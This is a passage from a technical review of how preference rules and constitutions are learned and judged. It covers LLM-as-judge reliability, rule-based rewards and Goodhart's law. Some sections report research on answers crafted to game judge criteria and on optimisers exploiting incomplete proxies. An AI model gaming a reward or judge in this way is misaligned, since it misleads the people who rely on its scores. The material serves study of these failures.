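The constitution helps most when the preferences differ from the choices the judge would make without it. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a data set of answers to general instructions, so that the less popular answer counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution learned from 65 comparisons, they matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 new pairs. The constitution did not improve results on the original labels, since GPT-4o already matched most of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o.

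A constitution can also reveal unwanted patterns in the data. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, a principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97% of the pairs and matched the votes on 57% of those. In AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of the pairs and matched the labels on 73% of those. Findeis and colleagues stress that such matches don't show why people chose as they did, and that different constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

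### One constitution, several decision rules

Clifford and colleagues compared five ways of combining up to 30 principles, using three data sets and six language models. They also tested ICAI+, a revised procedure that drops weak principles early and rewrites middling ones using examples where they succeed and fail. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly on new pairs. Guessing would get 50%.

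| How the principles decide | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and chooses | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model is about four points more accurate than the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest it fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences, in which case some of its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution. With the ICAI+ principles, the difference shrinks to one point, well within the margin of error. The two methods still choose different answers on 22% of the pairs, so similar accuracy doesn't mean they follow the same decision rule.

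The majority vote is easy to read but can produce cycles, even if the judge ranks the answers consistently on each principle. Letting the most accurate applicable principle decide is a lexicographic comparison, which is transitive if each principle ranks the answers, possibly with ties. But "not applicable" need not behave like a tie. For example, if the judge marks the accuracy principle as not applicable when two answers differ only slightly in accuracy, so that brevity decides instead, the choices can form a cycle like that of Tversky's employer, who ignored small differences in IQ.

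A decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, when d is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 leaves. A tree that reproduces the lexicographic comparison needs only 2d + 1 leaves, or 59. Clifford and colleagues think single trees did worse than the majority vote because they must stay small to be readable, and so cannot reproduce the vote exactly.

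The votes also depend on which language model judges the answers. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time. Models seem to interpret the same words differently, but most of the disagreement also appears when one model repeats the task.

### How often judges produce cycles

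Several researchers have counted cycles in the verdicts of judges that compare two answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the verdicts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions.

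| Task | Judge | Sets of three that violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Answers to instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Coherence of summaries | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| Coherence of summaries | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| Coherence of summaries | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| Coherence of summaries | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Long answers to questions | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
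| Long answers to questions | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| Long answers to questions | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking. All nine judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

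As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity least often when the three models whose answers it compared clearly differed in quality, and most often when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so often in every case. Xu and colleagues found that judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position explains some of the violations, but not all.

Even when cycles are rare on average, many documents have at least one, because eight summaries form 56 sets of three. In Gupta and Kumar's data, a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle for coherence, and up to two thirds did for fluency. On one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 sets, or 30%, which is more than the 25% that random verdicts would produce on average.

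Removing the cycles did little to improve accuracy. Gupta and Kumar computed the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts and compared it with a simple ranking by wins. The computed order agreed with human ratings better than the simple ranking for one judge, worse for another and equally well for two, and each difference was due to a single pair of summarization systems. Averaging verdicts can also remove cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 language models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions.

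The judges in all these tests had general instructions or a single criterion such as coherence, not a learned constitution. The results therefore don't show how often a judge would produce cycles if it had 30 principles and therefore more conflicts to resolve.

### AutoRule

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) turns comparisons into a scoring model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first reasons about why one answer in a pair is better. It then extracts explicit rules from each chain of reasoning and merges the duplicates, which shrinks the list to 1% or 2% of its original length. One set of rules comes from 256 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by a language model, and includes "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation."

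A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, then checks each answer against each rule and returns yes or no. The rule score is the share of rules that get a yes. In training, Wang and Xiong multiply this share by 10, subtract 7.5 and add the result to the score from an ordinary reward model, which is a neural network trained on comparisons. The rules therefore don't change the score of an answer that satisfies three quarters of them.

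Each answer has one total score, so the comparisons are transitive. The rule score is monotone in the verdicts because every rule has the same positive weight, so an extra yes always raises it. The total score is not guaranteed to be monotone, because changing an answer to satisfy another rule may lower the reward model's score by more than the rule adds.

Transitivity also requires each answer's score to stay the same from one comparison to the next. When Wang and Xiong ran the same checks 100 times with random sampling, on average 84% of the verdicts for UltraFeedback rules matched the more common verdict for the same answer and rule. They turned off random sampling in training, but a program that left it on and rescored the answers for every comparison could still produce cycles.

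In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audited AutoRule and Inverse Constitutional AI with DeepSeek-V3 as the main judge. When they repeated the judgments, the winning answer changed in 25.9% of cases with AutoRule's rules and in 37.8% with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Despite this large difference in stability, the two lists predicted preferences about equally well in a separate test with three judges, with accuracies of 68.2% and 67.5%.

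Wang and Xiong also used the rules to train a language model and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 21.6% of the comparisons after adjustment for length, while the best model trained without the rules won 16.8%. But they had also instructed the verifier to approve an answer only if it was concise and followed the rule. Without the conciseness requirement, the figure fell to 16.5%, so on this measure the extracted rules alone did no better than the best model trained without them.

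### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

An earlier scoring model from OpenAI learns how much each verdict should count. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use it to train a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. People write the rules as propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user", and a language model called the grader estimates the probability that each is true of an answer. The total score is

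score from an ordinary reward model + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

The φs are the grader's estimates and the ws are the learned weights. To fit the weights, the researchers generate four answers to each request, including an ideal one and one with forbidden content, and rank them according to the written policy. They then look for weights that put each better answer at least one point ahead of each worse one. Because each type of request has only 18 to 23 features, about 300 requests per type were enough for a low error rate.

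This model is transitive too, but its monotonicity isn't guaranteed, because the published fitting objective doesn't constrain the signs of the weights.

Checking the signs of the fitted weights afterwards isn't enough either, because some features combine several propositions, and a change in one verdict can therefore affect several terms of the sum. For example, if an ideal refusal must apologize and decline the request, and the grader gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their product of 0.72 counts towards the "ideal" class. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for ideal answers to −1 for forbidden content, but this generally led to more unnecessary refusals than the fitted weights did.

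The table compares the trained chatbots' results in a human evaluation. The F1 score combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high.

| Training | Free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

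The rules clearly reduced unnecessary refusals compared with the human safety data. Their advantage over the chatbot with no safety training is small here but was larger on 790 unsafe requests from real conversations. On those requests, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated 95% of answers safe for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards and 86% for the one with no safety training.

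### Monotone in the verdicts, not in the text

If a rule score is monotone, better verdicts from the judge never lower it, but a better answer can still score lower when the judge makes a mistake. Suppose someone corrects a wrong date in an answer and changes nothing else, and the judge now mistakenly decides that the answer criticizes the user. The corrected answer gets a lower score. The formula is still monotone, because the judge gave the corrected answer worse verdicts.

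Such mistakes are common enough to matter. OpenAI's largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, but only 82.9% of the time on whether an answer fully complied with the request. The smallest grader averaged 43.8%. The score for refusals uses 15 propositions. If the largest grader had an independent 6.4% chance of error on each, it would judge all 15 correctly for only 37% of answers.

Judges also react to details that have nothing to do with the answer. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of a rating scale but kept their definitions. After conversion back to the original numbers, agreement was lower in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them the drop exceeded the threshold for random variation. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the criteria changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even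 for the judge with the least overall bias.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to pick a winner. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, compared with about 50% if each verdict were a coin toss.

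*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias in 21 judges by how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. It finds less bias in frontier models, though GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 still exceeded the researchers' 5-point limit. A judge can score well on this measure and still reverse many verdicts when the answers swap places, if it favours the first position in some pairs and the second in others.

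Roy and colleagues looked for errors by having one language model write answers meant to score highly on each criterion while violating its purpose, and another check whether they did. The attempts succeeded 52% of the time against the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI and 50% of the time against AutoRule's rules. These figures are probably too high, since human annotators confirmed only 73% of the violations that the checking model reported in a calibration test. When Roy and colleagues reworded their own criteria to exclude known tricks, the success rate fell from 46% to 36%, and agreement between judges changed little.

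## What a monotone and transitive model can still get wrong

A model that classes every student as bad is useless, but it is monotone, because it never ranks a student below one they dominate, and transitive, because it assigns every student a class. The two properties rule out certain patterns of judgment, but they don't show that the model's judgments match the person's. Showing that requires other evidence, some of which must come from outside the model and its training data.

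### Five kinds of guarantee

People can mean five different things when they say that a rule-based preference model comes with a guarantee.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rules that represent the person's judgments exist | The person's verdicts on all possible alternatives have the cancellation property |
| The rules fit the training examples | A comparison of the two; for at-least rules, a perfect fit also needs examples that don't contradict dominance |
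| The model is monotone or transitive | The right form of rules and the right way of combining them, whatever the data |
| The model will rarely misjudge new cases | Enough random examples from the same source as the new cases |
| The model reflects what the person cares about | Attributes that cover everything that matters, correct directions, and judgments the person would stand by |

The equivalence theorem guarantees that suitable rules exist for anyone whose verdicts have the cancellation property, but not that an algorithm has found them. A model that only lists the training examples fits them perfectly but can't predict any other case. A model that errs on only 1% of new cases can still violate monotonicity within that 1%. A loan officer who wants loans repaid but never sees applicants' debts will misjudge some applicants, and a model that predicts the officer's verdicts almost perfectly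 will repeat those mistakes.

### How much the structure settles

Suppose the school director from the equivalence theorem has given only two verdicts. A student with medium marks in both subjects is good, and a student with bad mathematics and good literature is bad. Monotonicity extends these verdicts to five more profiles:

| Mathematics | Literature: bad | Literature: medium | Literature: good |
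|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad (implied) | Bad (implied) | Bad (judged) |
| Medium | Open | Good (judged) | Good (implied) |
| Good | Open | Good (implied) | Good (implied) |

Monotonicity cuts from 128 to three the number of ways to class the seven profiles that the director hasn't judged. The two open profiles can both be good, both be bad, or be split, with only the student who is good at mathematics classed as good.

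The director would actually accept one of the two open profiles and reject the other, but a learning algorithm could easily miss this. The shortest rule that separates the two judged profiles is "if mathematics is at least medium, then the student is good", which accepts both open profiles. A more cautious algorithm might copy both marks from the accepted example into its rule, which would reject both. Both models are monotone and transitive and fit the data, but each gets one open profile wrong.

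Mathematicians have counted exactly how many monotone functions there are when each criterion has only two values. These counts include the two functions that put every alternative in the same class.

| Criteria | Possible alternatives | All two-class functions | Monotone functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 168 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | 7,581 |
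| 6 | 64 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7,828,354 |

With six criteria, monotonicity rules out all but about one in every 2.4 trillion functions, but that still leaves nearly eight million. With seven criteria, about 2.4 trillion functions remain, as Ersek Uyanık (2023) notes in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*.

Transitivity excludes none of the functions in the table, because all of them assign classes. It does restrict pairwise models. Of the 27 complete relations on three alternatives, 13 are transitive, but one of those 13 is the reverse of the person's ranking.

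Additive scores that fit the same ranking of single features can also disagree about combinations. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) describe a person who ranks four features, from least to most valuable, as a, b, c and d. Giving them 1, 2, 3 and 5 points fits this ranking, and so does giving them 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first set of points puts a and d together ahead of b and c, by 6 to 5, while the second puts b and c ahead, by 7 to 6. Gilbert and colleagues therefore make a prediction only when all the simplest models that fit the data agree on it. An analyst who applied the same rule to the director's three possible classifications would give seven verdicts and leave two blank.

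### What learning theory promises

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Servedio (2025) surveys it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Under a PAC guarantee, the learned model has a probability of at least 1 − δ of misjudging at most a share ε of new cases. The guarantee applies when the examples are independent, new cases come from the same source as the examples, and the person's true policy belongs to a known class of functions.

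If that class contains N functions, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples. A function with an error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most N × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

m ≥ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] ÷ ε

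With six two-valued criteria, the formula gives 189 examples for an error of at most 10% at 95% confidence if the policy is monotone, and 474 if it can be any function. Both numbers exceed the 64 possible alternatives because random examples repeat and the formula covers the worst-case distribution they could be drawn from.

With more criteria, monotonicity alone leaves too many candidate functions. Of the 1,024 alternatives that ten criteria allow, 252 are good on exactly five criteria. None of these 252 dominates another, so every combination of verdicts on them is consistent with monotonicity, and there are at least 2²⁵² monotone functions. The formula then gives a sample size of more than 1,700, which exceeds the number of alternatives. Limiting the number of rules helps much more. If five at-least rules are enough to describe the policy, there are at most 2⁵⁰ candidates, and 377 examples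 suffice.

More refined analyses also find that general monotone functions are hard to learn. *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014) cites an algorithm by Bshouty and Tamon that reaches error ε in time n^(O(√n/ε)) for n two-valued attributes, when all alternatives are equally likely to appear as examples. According to *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions* (2023), the best upper and lower bounds nearly match, and both grow exponentially with √n/ε until they are about as large as the whole set of alternatives. Up to that point, halving the permitted error roughly squares both bounds.

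Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the rules quickly. On two-valued criteria, a set of at-least rules is a monotone DNF formula, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists the efficient PAC learning of these formulas as an open question. Restricting rules to lower bounds does not make the general problem easier, because an analyst can add a reversed copy of every attribute, which turns an upper bound on the original into a lower bound on the copy. An efficient learner for at-least rules that worked with every source of examples could therefore learn rule sets of any kind.

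Researchers have proved more for CP-nets, in which the better wine can depend on the dish. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) reviews a result that loop-free CP-nets are not efficiently PAC-learnable from arbitrary comparisons, even if each preference can depend on only a limited number of attributes. They become learnable when the two alternatives in every comparison differ in only one attribute, so the choice of comparisons can matter as much as their number.

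### What questions to the person add

A learner that can question the person can create informative examples instead of waiting for them. It can start from an accepted alternative, lower one criterion at a time and ask whether the alternative is still good.

Suppose the director accepts a student with good marks in both subjects. The director still accepts the student when the learner lowers mathematics to medium, but not when it lowers mathematics to bad, so medium is the threshold. The learner then keeps mathematics at medium and asks the same two questions about literature, where the threshold is also medium. These four questions give the rule "if both marks are at least medium, then the student is good". The director also accepts students with good mathematics and bad literature, whom this rule doesn't cover. The director has already rejected medium mathematics with bad literature, so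 the second rule is "if mathematics is good, then the student is good".

At-least rules can be learned efficiently by asking about chosen alternatives. On two-valued criteria, learning each rule takes at most one question per criterion. To find out whether a rule is missing, the learner can show the person the whole list of rules and ask for a counterexample, or check random examples until a long run contains no mistakes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives the general theorem for replacing the request for a counterexample with random examples.

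Counterexamples alone are not always enough to learn a policy efficiently. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) considers learners that can only propose complete rule lists of limited length and receive a counterexample to each. For some policies with only about log n rules, such a learner needs at least n^((log n)/3) rounds, which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

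Long policies still take many questions to learn, even when the questions are well chosen. Ersek Uyanık implements a method by Hansel that minimizes the number of questions in the worst case. It needs up to 10 questions for four criteria, 35 for six and 462 for ten. The worst case is a policy close to majority rule. If six criteria matter equally and an alternative must be good on at least four, the person has to accept all 15 alternatives that are good on exactly four and reject all 20 that are good on exactly three. Ersek Uyanık considers the number and difficulty of the questions the main obstacle to using such methods in practice.

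Wrong answers can also lead to wrong rules. If the director mistakenly accepts medium mathematics with bad literature, the learner drops the condition on literature from the first rule. People's answers also vary from day to day, as the kidney studies showed, so a learner should ask decisive questions more than once. Alanazi and colleagues adapt one of their algorithms for CP-nets to handle a limited number of wrong or missing answers.

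*Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) shows that finding the best cutoff can take many more questions when verdicts are inconsistent. With 1,000 alternatives on a single criterion and consistent verdicts, repeated halving finds the cutoff in at most ten questions. If some verdicts contradict dominance, finding the cutoff with the fewest errors can require a number of questions proportional to the number of alternatives. Far fewer can be enough if the learner accepts, on average, up to twice the minimum number of errors.

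### Errors that fit the data

Suppose the director also cares about attendance, but the data contain only marks. Contradictions in the data may reveal the omission, unless every strong mathematician in the sample attended regularly. In that case, the rule "if mathematics is at least good, then the student is good" fits every example and passes a test on other students from the same year, but it fails for a strong mathematician who never comes to class. Monotonicity makes this mistake harder to avoid, because the model must rate the absent student at least as highly as anyone with lower marks.

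Giving a criterion the wrong preference direction causes similar damage. If the criterion matters and the data are plentiful, the error produces many contradictions. But it can go unnoticed in an accurate model, as with blood glucose in Minoungou and colleagues' model of surgical patients. The monotonicity constraint then extends the error to glucose levels lower than any in the data.

When there are few examples, the learning algorithm determines most of the verdicts. Twenty criteria with two values each give 1,048,576 possible alternatives. If a person accepts one that is good on ten criteria, monotonicity determines the verdict for the 1,024 alternatives that are at least as good on every criterion. A hundred such judgments determine the verdicts for at most a tenth of all alternatives. The rest depend on the default class and the algorithm's preference for short rules. In the finished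 list, "otherwise, the alternative is bad" looks like one of the person's judgments, although the person may never have considered any of the alternatives it covers. An analyst could mark which verdicts follow from the examples and which come from the default.

Monotonicity does not limit a model's error rate, so a well-tested monotone model can become inaccurate when circumstances change. Servedio compares this situation to that of an animal that has learned which plants are edible in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Suppose a monotone credit model misjudges half of all self-employed applicants and nobody else. If the self-employed make up 4% of applicants, the error rate is 2%. If their share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 20%, even though the model and the bank's standards haven't changed.

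### When a system optimizes the model

A system that searches for high-scoring alternatives can itself create new circumstances for the model by finding alternatives unlike any in the training data. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this form from the ordinary gap between a measure and a goal. The model may cause no trouble on typical alternatives, but hard optimization leads away from them.

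Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the measure omits something the person values. Their argument has four main premises:

- The person's utility strictly increases with each of several attributes of the world.
- The machine optimizes a proxy that strictly increases with only some of these attributes.
- Resources are limited, so the machine can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another.
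- The machine keeps optimizing the proxy as far as the limits allow.

The first theorem states that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

In their example, a company recommends content to users. It values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and its utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

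| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is monotone in both of its criteria and ranks options transitively, but maximizing it leaves the company worse off than at the start. The company does benefit at first, so a test that stopped midway would make the proxy look good.

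The second theorem gives two conditions under which losses can be arbitrarily large. Going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimizing the proxy then eventually pushes utility below that level. In the example, the floor of zero limits the damage.

A classifier made of threshold rules doesn't meet the second premise, because its output stops rising once an alternative reaches the top class. Under the rule "if revenue and engagement are both at least 5, then the state is good", the machine has no reason to push revenue and engagement past 5, but also none to protect diversity and well-being. The rule puts the midway state, with a utility of 20, in the same class as a state with values of 5, 5, 0 and 0, whose utility is 10.

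Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the machine to keep all omitted attributes constant, so that a suitably chosen proxy can rise only when utility does. The second is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes on which extra resources would currently raise utility the most. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, which the proxy correctly rewards. The proxy should change when all four values reach 5. Regular updates guarantee improvement as long as some attributes are still clearly more worthwhile than others, the machine wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for people to react.

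In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which the machine-learning conference accepted in 2020, one reviewer wrote that the results depend heavily on the assumption of strictly increasing functions, and that the second theorem nearly restates its own condition. Another objected to keeping omitted attributes constant, since a machine might then have to keep cutting a growing tree to hold its height steady. The same reviewer noted that choosing the most worthwhile attributes requires knowing the person's utility function, in which case the machine could optimize that instead. These objections weaken the paper's remedies more than its warning. A fourth reviewer doubted that AI systems would be general enough for the model to apply, which was a stronger objection in 2020 than it is now.

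Later researchers examined how the proxy's errors affect the result of optimizing it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, optimization does little harm. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring alternatives. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

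*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that underrating a mediocre answer can make training more successful. But if that answer closely resembles the best one, underrating it can prevent the system from learning to give the best answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case in which a score appears to predict acceptability in training, but optimizing it lowers the share of acceptable outputs. Accuracy on a test set is therefore not enough to tell whether a score is safe to optimize.

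Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a person's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a very capable system is to optimize it safely. Their lower bound, in bits, is

[V × log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))] ÷ p

Here V is the lowest acceptable average value, B is roughly the value from optimizing an arbitrary objective, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. With V = 0.5, B = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two alternatives provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

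The main weakness of this result is that it assumes the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but they still treat the groups of outcomes as independent. Monotone preferences violate this independence, since accepting one alternative can imply accepting a thousand others. The bound therefore doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are known to be monotone in a complete list of criteria. It is more worrying for objectives that cover whole future histories, because nobody has such a list for them.

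Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can improve on doing nothing, even if the objective contains little information. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly finds that the true reward often rises before it falls, as in the recommendation example. Stopping early can prevent the fall but may give up some of the gains.

### Finding the remaining errors

Monotonicity holds for every possible alternative, including those that appear only after circumstances change or an optimizer starts searching. If a credit model is monotone in income, raising an applicant's income while all else stays the same will never turn an approval into a refusal. A statistical bound, such as an error rate of 1%, doesn't guarantee this for any particular applicant.

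Monotonicity also makes an at-least rule easier to check, because a person needs to judge only the weakest alternative the rule accepts. If the director accepts a student with good mathematics and bad literature, every student with good mathematics should be acceptable. To check for missing rules, the person judges the strongest alternatives the model rejects. These shortcuts assume that the person's judgments are monotone in the recorded criteria, which may not be true if a criterion is missing. So the person should also consider what could make a student with good mathematics unacceptable, such as poor attendance. That is easier with a short rule that mentions only mathematics than with a table of neural-network weights.

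People may not find errors this way. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about how plausible learned rules were in four domains. The participants didn't prefer shorter rules, and in two domains they slightly preferred longer ones. The paper relates this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. Extra conditions might therefore make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

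A 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues found that experts considered rules more acceptable when they were monotone. That helps a good model gain acceptance, but it could also help a bad one, since a monotone rule that wrongly ignores attendance looks as sensible as one that is right to ignore it. Other experiments have measured how well people could apply learned rules to new problems, or how quickly they could complete tasks with a decision tree.

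People can like a rule or apply it correctly without noticing that it misrepresents their own preferences. To test directly whether they notice, researchers could learn rules from each participant's judgments, plant errors in some of the rules, such as a reversed direction or a deleted criterion, and count how many errors the participant finds. Deleted criteria would probably be harder to spot than reversed directions, because nothing in the remaining rules shows that a criterion is missing.
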